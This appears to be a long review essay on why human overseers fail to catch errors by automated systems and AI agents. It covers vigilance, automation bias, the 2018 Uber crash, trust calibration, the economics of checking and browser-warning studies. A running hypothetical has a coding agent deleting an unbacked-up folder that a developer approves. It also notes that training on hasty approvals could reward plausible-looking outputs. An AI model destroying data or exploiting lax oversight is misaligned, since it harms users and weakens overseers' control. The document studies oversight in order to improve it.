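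Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) tested the two accounts against each other in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*. In their first experiment, 595 students spent nine minutes looking for a zero among forward and backward Ds, each visible for 40 milliseconds. Everyone had a ten-second pause between blocks, and half the students also saw their accuracy score for the block just finished. Sensitivity fell clearly in the group without scores (effect size 0.60) and hardly at all in the group with them. A second experiment, with 99 students and twice the duration, gave a similar result, although sensitivity declined somewhat in both groups. Depletion does not easily explain this, because both groups rested equally and seeing a score does not restore a depleted resource. But a third experiment, with 281 students at another university,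 showed no benefit from feedback. Those students did better at the task throughout, so feedback may mainly help people who would otherwise struggle.

The dispute over whether watching depletes people or they simply disengage matters for the design of oversight. If watching depletes them, they need shorter shifts. If they disengage, an employer could also give them a reason to stay engaged, such as regular feedback on what they caught and missed. Overseers of real systems seldom get this feedback, since nobody knows about the errors that everyone missed.

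The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where experimenters give a pointless monitoring task to people who have nothing at stake. Some evidence supports him. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of people examining mammograms for signs of cancer, in which sensitivity did not fall with time, but it also cites studies of automated driving and military surveillance in which detection did fall. In some more complex experiments, with up to 36 sources to watch, performance barely declined over several hours, but people missed many signals from the start. The half-hour limit is therefore a poor guide to how long someone can usefully supervise an agent.

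### Bainbridge's ironies

Even a perfectly alert overseer would have problems, according to Bainbridge (1983) in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants with some examples from aircraft. She argues that designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks may not make a sensible job. Most often, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

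Taking over from automation requires practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with a few well-judged actions, whereas a novice overshoots and sets it oscillating. These skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching may have become a novice. Knowledge of the plant also depends on practice, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Some of Bainbridge's contemporaries worried that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Researchers have since measured skill loss in several professions.

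The operator also needs to know the current state of the plant. Operators who ran a process manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to take over in a hurry can't prepare this way. By then something has probably gone wrong, and the process needs unusual actions from a person who is more skilled and less busy than average, but under automation the operator is out of practice and suddenly overloaded.

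Drawing on Mackworth's work, Bainbridge also concluded that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when little happens, so an automatic alarm has to detect rare faults. But then someone must notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

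In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". A plant installs a computer because it makes some decisions better and faster than a person does. The operator therefore cannot check those decisions as quickly as the computer makes them, and may have no better standard to check them against.

That goes too far, because a system can make better decisions on average and still lack a fact that its overseer has. For example, a developer who remembers that a colleague keeps measurements in `data/cache` can correct an agent that writes better code than the developer does. Bainbridge allowed that operators could judge, at some more general level, whether a computer's decisions were acceptable. Her point about takeover is stronger, because it holds even when the overseer knows exactly what a good outcome looks like.

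In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge noted that some operators resisted the role of monitor. At one automated plant she knew of, night-shift operators switched to manual control unless a manager was there. She explained that monitoring is very boring but very responsible work, and gives people no chance to acquire the skills the responsibility requires.

### Out of the loop

Operators who watch reliable automation can lack situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. A developer watching an agent might see in the log that the disk is full and understand that the agent will need to free some space. But the developer will have time to intervene only by also foreseeing that the agent will delete the largest folder it can find.

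People who hand a task to automation tend to lose track of what is happening, which makes them slow to notice a failure and recover from it. Endsley called this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. In a 1995 experiment, she and Esin Kiris had people make driving decisions with varying amounts of help from an automated adviser, which then broke down. Once it failed, participants who had relied on full automation took longer to make decisions than those who had worked without automation. They had perceived about as much as the others but understood it less well.

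That result casts doubt on attempts to repair oversight by displaying more information. These people had received the information but had not done the work of using it, and doing that work seems to be how people come to understand a situation.

### Complacency and automation bias

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested whether reliable automation makes people worse at catching its failures. Participants in a simple flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. Participants had to step in whenever the system missed one. The system corrected a constant 87.5% or 56.25% of malfunctions for some participants, and switched between the two rates every ten minutes for others.

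Participants whose automated system had constant reliability caught 33% of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose system varied in reliability caught 82%. The gap emerged after about 20 minutes. The researchers called the poorer monitoring complacency, and consistent reliability seems to have caused it more than high reliability did.

If overseers caught 33% of the failures of the system that handled 87.5% of malfunctions, people and automation together dealt with roughly 92% of malfunctions. The variable system handled only 72% on average, but its overseers were more watchful, which brought the combined total to about 95%. This small gain is a poor reason to make automation less reliable on purpose, because people had to do far more of the work, and an overseer who caught 82% of the better system's failures would have brought the total to about 98%.

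In a second experiment, however, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly all the failures whether or not reliability varied. So people missed failures mainly when they had something else to do. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman tested a system that failed only once in a 30-minute session. People who were also flying and people doing a very simple watching task were more likely to catch the failure in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. Those who watched only the more complex engine display did equally well in both periods. Apparently, people can miss failures either because they have too much to do or because they have too little to think about.

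Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students carry out a simulated flight task using gauges that were always accurate. Some students also had a computer that pointed out events and recommended responses, and it was usually right. When the computer failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. These failures to respond were errors of omission, in which people assume nothing is wrong because the automation hasn't alerted them. Students also made errors of commission, following the computer's wrong recommendations about 65% of the time even though the gauges contradicted them.

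The two kinds of error call for different precautions with an agent. A developer makes an error of omission by assuming that the agent would have asked before doing anything dangerous, and an error of commission by approving a deletion because the agent describes the files as temporary. Clearer approval prompts might reduce errors of commission, but they cannot reduce errors of omission, because in those cases the agent never shows a prompt.

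In 2010, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research and argued that complacency and automation bias both arise from how people direct their attention. When several tasks compete, people shift attention away from the automated one, and each uneventful hour reinforces the habit. This explains why failures became easy to catch when the gauges were the only task. It also explains why some people look at information that contradicts an automated recommendation, don't take in what it means, and still follow the recommendation. Parasuraman and Manzey found these effects in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple instructions to be careful do not prevent them.

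On this account, most people would behave in the same way, although "complacency" sounds like a character flaw. It is often reasonable to move attention from a system that seldom fails to a task that needs constant work. How reasonable it is depends on trust in the system and on how much effort checking takes.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report on the crash the following year.

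The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each change disrupted its prediction of her path. It never identified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second at that point, to avoid braking hard for false alarms, and relied on the operator to act. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator, who had been looking down, looked back at the road about a second before the collision and braked only after it.

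According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it also described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, and criticised Uber for inadequate safety assessment, poor supervision of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had earlier reduced the number of people in each car from two to one, and managers rarely checked the camera footage of operators.

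Both the operator and the role Uber gave her can be blamed for the death. She chose to use a phone at the wheel, and many operators in the same job did not kill anyone. But Uber had assigned one person to watch a car that usually drove itself competently, and made that person the only protection during the second when braking mattered most.

The crash also shows that poor communication does not explain every failure of oversight. An alert 0.2 seconds before impact could not have worked, however it was worded, because drivers need longer than that to react. An earlier alert would have helped, but the software had not yet identified Herzberg as a hazard, so nothing would have triggered one. Only someone already watching the road could have stepped in. The remedies were to give the operator a partner, check that the operator was watching, or let the car brake. After the crash, Uber put a second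 operator back in the cars and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

### Agents that wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to current AI agents. They claim that using these systems erodes the abilities needed to oversee them, or that "oversight degrades the overseer". A developer who delegates a repair to an agent gets less practice at finding faults and loses track of how the program works. The agent also produces more material than anyone can review, so developers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

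AI companies use people's approvals and ratings to train and evaluate their systems, which creates a problem Bainbridge did not have to consider. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next round of oversight worse. This could happen without anyone at an AI company intending it, as long as approval counts as success whether or not the person looked at the output.

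This is a position paper, and its evidence is uneven. The older findings on monitoring are solid, but much of what it cites about agents is developers' own accounts, and nobody has yet measured the predicted training loop in a deployed agent. A critic could answer that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can get used to them. The first reply is somewhat persuasive. The second could also weaken their own case, because findings about last year's agents may not apply to this year's.

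Better explanations and logs are necessary, but they are not enough, because reading them takes attention that the overseer is already struggling to maintain, and no interface can give a rest to someone who has been approving requests for hours. Changes to the job could help too. Organisations could enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly do the work unaided, and avoid having people oversee work they benefit from. Interfaces could ask people to record their own view before showing the agent's.

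### What restores detection

Most of these proposals assume that the overseer's role can be repaired, and experiments partly support this. Varying the reliability of the automation raised detection from 33% to 82%, although an aircraft system that periodically worked badly would be unacceptable. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them, which may be a less disruptive way to get the same benefit. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures because operators would stop trusting it. Planted errors might avoid this problem if overseers know about them and learn afterwards which ones they were. They would also provide the feedback that real oversight lacks, but would train people only on the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

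Doing part of the task themselves also helps people oversee automation. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, people who shared decisions with the automated adviser kept more of their understanding than those who left everything to it. Parasuraman and colleagues found in 1996 that handing the engine gauges back to participants for ten minutes mid-session made them better at catching failures afterwards. Bainbridge had already proposed that plant operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift. But an active role can be badly designed. She cites a study in which a computer's help made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

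Changing how information is presented improves monitoring in some cases but not in others. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect more signals when the signals are stronger, last longer, or can be seen and heard at the same time. In one experiment, making sounds louder halfway through improved detection for the rest of the session. But when Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the automated gauges from the edge of the screen to the centre in a small 1997 study, participants with constantly reliable automation still monitored it poorly.

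A developer can usually halt a coding agent and take half an hour to work out what it has been doing. This is a large advantage over the machines in this research, because it removes much of the difficulty of taking over in a hurry. Bainbridge's hardest cases were processes that nobody could simply stop, such as an aircraft in flight. Where shutting down was easy and cheap, she recommended doing it automatically. Someone or something still has to stop the coding agent before it deletes the folder. If the agent pauses by itself before every irreversible command, the developer has to answer its requests instead of keeping watch.

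## How trust and the cost of checking decide what people heed

A developer may notice an agent's request to run `rm -rf` on a folder called "cache", know that the command permanently deletes files, and still approve it without looking inside. The agent's last hundred commands were fine, such folders are nearly always disposable, and checking would take a minute. On this account, overseers mostly notice and understand outputs well enough, but their response depends on how reliable they think the system is, how much they think is at stake, and how much effort a check would take. Cranor's framework treats these as matters of intention.

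The best argument for this view is that it explains why the same person treats similar messages differently. A developer might approve ten deletions with little scrutiny and then stop to study a payment, which neither bad wording nor fatigue explains. The view also fits some of the evidence already described. In the phishing experiment, people's trust in a warning correlated strongly with whether they obeyed it. People watching an automatic engine monitor caught far more of its failures when its reliability varied.

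In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), twenty university students used OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent, for five everyday tasks. They gave it wide freedom to advise and to do low-stakes jobs, but wanted to confirm anything irreversible or visible to other people. They also regretted letting the agent act without a preview, even when they rated the result a success. Confused or inattentive people would be unlikely to match their caution to the stakes this way. But these are stated preferences, and someone who wants a confirmation step may still not read it.

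### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the standard vocabulary for what people do with automation. Use means voluntarily switching it on or off. Misuse means relying on it too much, so that people fail to monitor it or let it bias their decisions. Disuse means neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse means designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the people involved, which produces the leftover jobs that Bainbridge described.

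*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of misuse and disuse. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers offered.

Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, so it deserves more attention than it usually gets. Suppose a company has its coding agent ask for approval before running every command because that is the easiest safeguard to build. Some developers will approve every command without reading it, and others will stop using the agent. The company created the conditions for both responses, even though they look like failings of the user.

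### What trust rests on

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They define trust as the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and that person has something to lose. Beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and circumstances affect whether people act on that intention. An operator can trust an automatic controller and still not use it because there is no time to switch it on or the effort outweighs the benefit. Similarly, a developer with a deadline can approve an agent's command without much trust in the agent.

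People base their trust on three kinds of information:

- **Performance** is what the system does, including its record so far. The developer has seen a hundred commands go well.
- **Process** is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. The developer might know that the agent never checks for a backup before deleting a folder.
- **Purpose** is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as intended. This agent's makers built it to repair programs, and looking after research data was no part of the plan.

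In the running example, the performance record encourages trust, while process and purpose both give reasons for caution. A developer who considers only the record will miss those reasons. Lee and See also report that trust based on only one of the three tends to be volatile, and that trust based on understanding an agent's motives is less fragile than trust based only on its reliability.

How well trust matches a system's abilities can be described in several ways. Calibration is the overall match. Trusting a system more than its abilities warrant (overtrust) leads to misuse, and trusting it less (distrust) leads to disuse. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. If an agent succeeds at 60% of one kind of task and 99% of another, and a developer expects about 80% from both, the developer is right on average but their trust has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely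 trust is tied to particular functions and moments. The students who used OpenClaw judged it task by task, so their trust had fairly high functional specificity. A developer's trust is less specific if confidence in the agent's code carries over to its handling of data.

People can be disposed to trust automation without overtrusting it. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. They tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to circumstances. If so, an employer who chose overseers for their general suspicion might end up with worse ones.

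*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers typically test whether trust is appropriate by varying how trustworthy a system is and measuring how much people rely on it. Because these studies use reliance as their measure of trust, explaining reliance by trust is circular. Studies that measure beliefs separately from reliance, or that change the odds and the stakes directly, are more informative.

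### Compliance and reliance

People can trust an alarm in two ways. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means not taking precautions while it is silent. If an agent asks a developer only about commands it classes as risky, the developer complies by examining each request and relies on the agent by leaving it alone the rest of the time. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) found the first signs of this distinction in an experiment that resembled controlling a production process. Students partly adjusted their responses to how valid a warning was, but they kept responding to worthless warnings until the end of the experiment.

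Meyer argued in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) that people ought to comply with alerts according to the share of alerts that are right, and rely on the system's silence according to the share of silences that are right. False alarms should therefore reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, technical report 2006, journal article 2007) tested whether people behave this way. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, a failure that occurred in 40 of 80 half-minute trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm sounded for every failure but also on 32 of the 40 normal trials. The fourth group's alarm never sounded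 falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students with imperfect alarms knew which kind of error to expect.

Misses had the predicted effect. When the miss-prone alarm sounded, students responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect alarm (0.41), so their compliance was intact. False alarms damaged both compliance and reliance. Students with the false-alarm-prone system took 1.69 seconds to respond to a genuine alarm, presumably because they checked the gauge first. They also tracked the target worse while the alarm was silent. Since this alarm never missed a failure, they could safely have ignored the gauge then, but apparently they kept looking at it. These students' sensitivity (*d′*) to failures was 2.0, compared with 3.0 for students who had no alarm.

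The exact figures matter less than the pattern because each group had only about eight students. False alarms did not harm tracking significantly more than misses did, so the experiment doesn't establish that false alarms are worse in every respect.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), looked for the same asymmetry in systems that make both kinds of error. Sixty students searched blurred pictures for the digit 3, with a red or green cue before each picture. The accuracy of the green cues had no effect on compliance with the red ones. But when only 75% of the red cues were right, students did not rely on the green ones at all, although 90% of those were right. Both cues were visible and students learned after every trial whether they had been right, so this result is harder to explain by the common idea that false alarms are easier to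 notice than misses. People may fear misses more, so that any kind of error makes them unwilling to relax. The asymmetry isn't universal, however. In a 2009 experiment with aerial photographs, Rice found that misses also reduced compliance somewhat.

These experiments bear on how readily an agent should be designed to ask developers for input. Needless requests may make developers slower to act on the important ones, and may also lead them to watch the agent closely when it has no reason to ask. That would waste the attention that selective requests are supposed to save.

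### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

In the joystick experiment, the false-alarm-prone system's alerts were correct 56% of the time. Alarms for rare events are correct far less often, even when the technology is good.

Suppose that an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. An alarm catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the safe actions. There are 9,990 safe actions, so it raises about 500 false alarms alongside the 9 correct ones:

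9 / (9 + 499.5) ≈ 1.8%

More than 98% of the alerts are false, almost entirely because of the low base rate of the events the alarm is meant to detect. The alarm's sensitivity, 2.9, is respectable. Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because nobody considered the base rate when deciding how to trade off false alarms against misses.

Raising the alarm's threshold makes a larger share of its alerts correct, but it also makes the alarm miss more dangerous actions. If the designers keep the same sensitivity but flag just one safe action in a thousand, the usual bell-curve assumptions imply that about 30% of alerts will be correct and that the alarm will catch only four or five of the ten dangerous actions. To raise the share of correct alerts without more misses, the designers need a more sensitive detector.

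Whether alerts are worth reading depends on how much effort reading them takes and how much harm it might prevent. An overseer who learns that 98% of alerts are false might reasonably conclude that they aren't worth reading, but this could be wrong if they are quick to read and the true ones warn of serious harm.

### When a check is worth making

Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the harm, *L* the loss if the action goes ahead, and *c* the cost of checking. (This *d* has nothing to do with the sensitivity *d′*.) Someone who approves without checking can expect to lose *pL* on average. Someone who checks pays *c* and still suffers the harms that the check fails to reveal, which come to *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Checking is the better choice when

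*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The rule assumes that the overseer will approve unless the check turns something up, and that a check never leads to a needless refusal.

Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful, the resulting loss would be $1,000, and checking an action takes a minute of the developer's time, worth $0.40. A check that reveals half of all harms saves $0.50 on average, so it is worth making. One that reveals only a tenth saves $0.10, which is less than the developer's time is worth. If the possible loss were $10,000, even the weaker check would save $1.00 and be worth making.

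So people can be right to skip a check even when they know the danger is real. In the running example, a developer who opens `data/cache` and sees hundreds of files with meaningless names learns little. If the agent listed the files that have no backup, the check would be quicker and more informative. On this account, improving checks in these ways is a better approach than making warnings sterner.

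The alarm from the last example changes *p*, and with it the value of a check. The table keeps the loss at $1,000.

| Situation | Chance of harm | Value of a check that reveals half of harms | Value of a check that reveals a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm in use | 0.1% | $0.50 | $0.10 |
| Alarm has sounded | 1.8% | $8.85 | $1.77 |
| Alarm is silent | 0.01% | $0.05 | $0.01 |

When a check costs $0.40, every alert is worth checking, even though 98% of alerts are false. Ignoring the alarm because it is usually wrong is therefore a mistake in this case, though a natural one. When the alarm is silent, it is sensible not to check, because a check would save at most five cents. But if the possible loss rises to $10,000, the better check becomes worthwhile even when the alarm is silent.

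### Herley's defence of ignoring advice

The best-known argument that people are right to skip such precautions is in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), by Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft. The paper covers three kinds of security advice: rules for passwords, instructions for spotting false web addresses, and warnings about websites' security certificates. Herley argues that this advice burdens people more than it benefits them, whereas experts had often attributed its neglect to laziness or ignorance.

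His condition for good advice is essentially the checking rule. The effort of following the advice must be less than the reduction in the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Everyone makes the effort every day, but only the few who would have become victims benefit. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up, advice that prevented every attack would be worth following only if it took each user less than 0.98 seconds a day.

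Cormac Herley takes an estimate that phishing costs Americans $60 million a year and divides it among 180 million people online, which gives 33 cents each. Following advice to read web addresses carefully, at a minute a day, would take each person about six hours a year and prevent an average of 2.22 minutes of cleaning up after attacks. On these figures, the advice would take 164 times as much time as it saved. Herley also found no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved anyone from harm.

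Herley thinks experts went wrong by describing the worst case, when users respond to what usually happens, and by giving no weight to users' time. He recommends finding out how often each attack succeeds, dropping outdated advice, ranking the rest, and aiming it at the people most at risk. He doesn't conclude that all security advice is useless.

The argument applies easily to approval prompts. Each prompt may be justified on its own, but together they use up users' limited effort, and a company that adds another seldom considers the extra effort it requires of them. However, three features of Herley's cases are not always present with approval prompts.

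Herley's figures describe a world in which many people already take precautions. He notes that criminals seldom put certificates on false websites, because a site without one avoids the risk of a warning. This may partly explain why certificate warnings catch so few criminals. If everyone ignored the warnings, attackers would have less reason to avoid triggering them. The present rate of harm can therefore understate what a precaution is worth.

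Averages also hide large differences between people. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, estimated the effects of offering two-factor authentication, which requires a code from the user's phone at each login, to workers in an online marketplace. Under their assumptions about risk, requiring everyone to use it would result in a net loss of $126 per thousand workers, whereas having only those who stood to benefit use it would result in a net gain of $96. They acknowledge that the inputs were fairly arbitrary, but the calculation supports Herley's advice to target precautions and is evidence against a general policy of ignoring them.

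The third factor is who bears the loss. American banks usually refunded customers' losses from fraud, so a customer who ignored the advice saved time at little risk. Herley's phishing calculation doesn't depend on this, since 33 cents is too little even if users bear the whole loss. But it can determine whether an overseer checks at all. If a check costs the developer $0.40 and saves $0.50 on average, it is worth making. But if the measurements belong to a colleague and the developer would bear only a tenth of the loss, the check saves the developer only five cents. It is then rational for the developer to skip it, even though this leaves the two of them worse off overall. Better wording or more training would not change this. An employer could hold overseers responsible for what they approve, but someone who is blamed for every harmful approval and never for delays has a reason to refuse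 too much.

### How well people judge the odds

Even an overseer who bears the whole loss needs reasonable estimates of *p* and *d*, and both are hard to learn from experience. Harm is rare, which makes *p* hard to estimate. If one command in a thousand is harmful, there is a 90% chance that a hundred commands in a row will be harmless, and if one in a hundred is harmful, the chance is still 37%. The developer therefore can't tell from a clean record which kind of agent this is, yet in the example above, the weaker check is worth making at one in a hundred but not at one in a thousand. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that people adjust their estimates of an AI system's accuracy as they watch it succeed and fail, but that these estimates often lag behind its true performance. *d* is even harder to learn, because overseers rarely find out what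 their checks missed.

In an experiment, Redmiles and colleagues gave 125 online workers a simulated bank account holding up to $5 of real money. Each participant knew the chance that a simulated hacker would empty the account (1%, 20% or 50%) and how much of that risk two-factor authentication would remove (50% or 90%). In the first round, 48% made the choice that was worth more to them after counting their time, and in the second round 58% did. Choosing at random between the two options would have produced about 50%.

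The participants still responded to the risk and to the time it took to log in. In the first round, 63% chose well when the risk was high, compared with 33% when it was lowest. People who had been slow to log in during the first round were less likely to choose the extra step in the second. But the best predictor of someone's second choice was their first. People seem to consider the right factors but weigh them wrongly, and to rely a good deal on habit.

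Whether people take a precaution also depends on whether they believe it will work (response efficacy) and whether they believe they can carry it out (self-efficacy). In the checking rule, someone with low response efficacy puts *d* near zero, and someone with low self-efficacy also expects *c* to be high. Participants were more likely to choose the authentication if they learned it would remove 90% of the risk rather than 50%. The experiment did not measure self-efficacy, although people with more internet skill made better choices. A demonstration might strengthen both beliefs in a developer who has never inspected a backup. Developers can also be overconfident, for example if they think a glance at a command would reveal most problems.

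### Aversion to algorithms, and preference for them

People's estimates of reliability also depend on whether they think a machine or a person is advising them. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had participants choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. Participants who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion, and found that people lose confidence in a machine more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistake.

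Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in 2019. Their participants made estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and could revise them after receiving advice. They moved their estimates further towards the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from people. The preference weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own.

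The two findings are compatible, because the people Dietvorst's team studied had seen an algorithm err and those in the experiments by Logg's team generally had not. People may begin with high expectations of a machine and then react strongly to its first visible mistake. A developer who behaved this way would trust an agent too much until it deleted something valuable, and too little afterwards. Dietvorst's team later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. That is a reason to let developers edit an agent's commands as well as accept or refuse them.

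Rejecting good advice can do as much harm as accepting bad advice, and *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that researchers have studied it less. The students who searched for the digit 3 would have done better by following the cues without looking at the pictures. When the cues were most reliable, this would have given a sensitivity of 3.0, but the students reached only 2.0 to 2.4.

### Fluent answers and higher stakes

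Recent experiments with conversational AI mostly find the opposite error. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so participants could not sensibly save effort by following its advice.

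In the first of five experiments, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In the third, access to AI raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 on the researchers' scale and lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%. The effect persisted when the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines.

Some participants earned ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, so answering paid only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. The money made them somewhat more careful, as expected if people weigh stakes against effort. In the fourth experiment, which reminded people of the stakes before every question, they consulted the AI 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3, and their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. But they still declined to answer only 8% of the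 questions, compared with 41% for people who had the same incentive and no AI.

Shaw and Nave obtained a similar result with reasoning puzzles in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They secretly programmed a chatbot to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). They call uncritical acceptance of its answers "cognitive surrender". In an experiment with 450 people, half received a 20-cent bonus and learned at once whether each answer was right (PsyPost, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*). The bonus and feedback improved their results, but faulty advice still made them less accurate. People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its errors.

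These results partly support the idea that trust and the cost of checking decide what people heed. Stakes changed how often people sought advice, and trust predicted who would follow it. But the results count against the idea that people strike roughly the right balance, because the participants badly overestimated how reliable the advice was. They had little way of knowing this, since most had presumably found AI useful elsewhere and the researchers had picked questions that it would get wrong. Stronger models were often right on all but the hardest question. Lee and See would say the participants' trust had low functional specificity, because they carried over confidence from tasks that AI does well to one that it did badly. The incentive was also only ten or twenty cents, and an overseer with a career at stake might try harder.

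Higher stakes alone will not help much if overseers misjudge the odds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) leaves open whether users perceive an agent's reliability accurately. It proposes testing whether figures based on an agent's measured consistency and predictability would calibrate trust better than the agent's stated confidence. Each kind of action would need its own figures, since an agent's record at editing code reveals little about how often it deletes something irreplaceable.

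## Whether attention fades however a request is presented

Even an overseer who correctly judges an agent's reliability still has to read its requests, and there may be hundreds of them. Researchers who treat oversight as communication expect people to keep reading requests if they are well designed. Those who study monitoring expect habituation, meaning that people respond less as they see more requests, whatever the design. An experiment could settle this by showing people many requests in different designs and testing whether a better design stops the decline or only slows it.

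### Twenty-five million browser warnings

By 2013, many security experts believed that people ignored nearly every warning, and laboratory studies seemed to support them. In one from 2006, 15 of 22 participants quickly dismissed a browser warning without reading it. In *Alice in Warningland*, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt tested the experts' belief against ordinary browser use. Firefox and Chrome recorded how often people who had agreed to share data continued to a website after seeing a warning.

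| Subject of the warning | Continued in Firefox | Continued in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Invalid certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Nearly all the warnings about malicious software and phishing were correct, so the ideal rate of continuing past them was close to zero, and most people did heed them. Responses to certificate warnings are harder to judge. These warnings appear when the browser cannot confirm a site's identity, which may be because of an attack but is often because the site's owner has set something up badly. Earlier research had found that a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered a false warning, so someone who continued may have been right to do so.

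The figures disprove the belief that people ignore all warnings, but the rates at which users clicked through the two browsers' certificate warnings differed by 37 percentage points. If design caused the difference, that would strongly support the communication view. Akhawe and Felt considered five explanations for it.

Firefox users had to click three times to get past the certificate warning, and Chrome users only once. The extra clicks probably mattered little, because Chrome's other warnings took two clicks and Firefox's took one, yet a larger share of Chrome users still continued. Firefox's certificate warning also had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title, which probably helped deter people. But the browsers' other warnings also looked different from each other, and the shares of users who continued past them differed by only 9 and 16 percentage points. These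 smaller gaps also suggest that differences between the browsers' users account for only a few points.

The other explanations concern which warnings people saw. Chrome blocked certain important sites, such as PayPal, if their certificates were faulty, and the study counted only warnings that people could override. Firefox let users decide in more of these cases, where they had good reason to leave. This could explain up to 15 of the 37 points. Firefox also saved a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Someone who left one suspicious site and visited another nine times would therefore have continued past 50% of warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.

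The gap may therefore come more from how the browsers generated warnings than from how people read them. Approval rates for coding agents call for the same caution, because they depend on what the agent requests approval for and whether it saves the answers.

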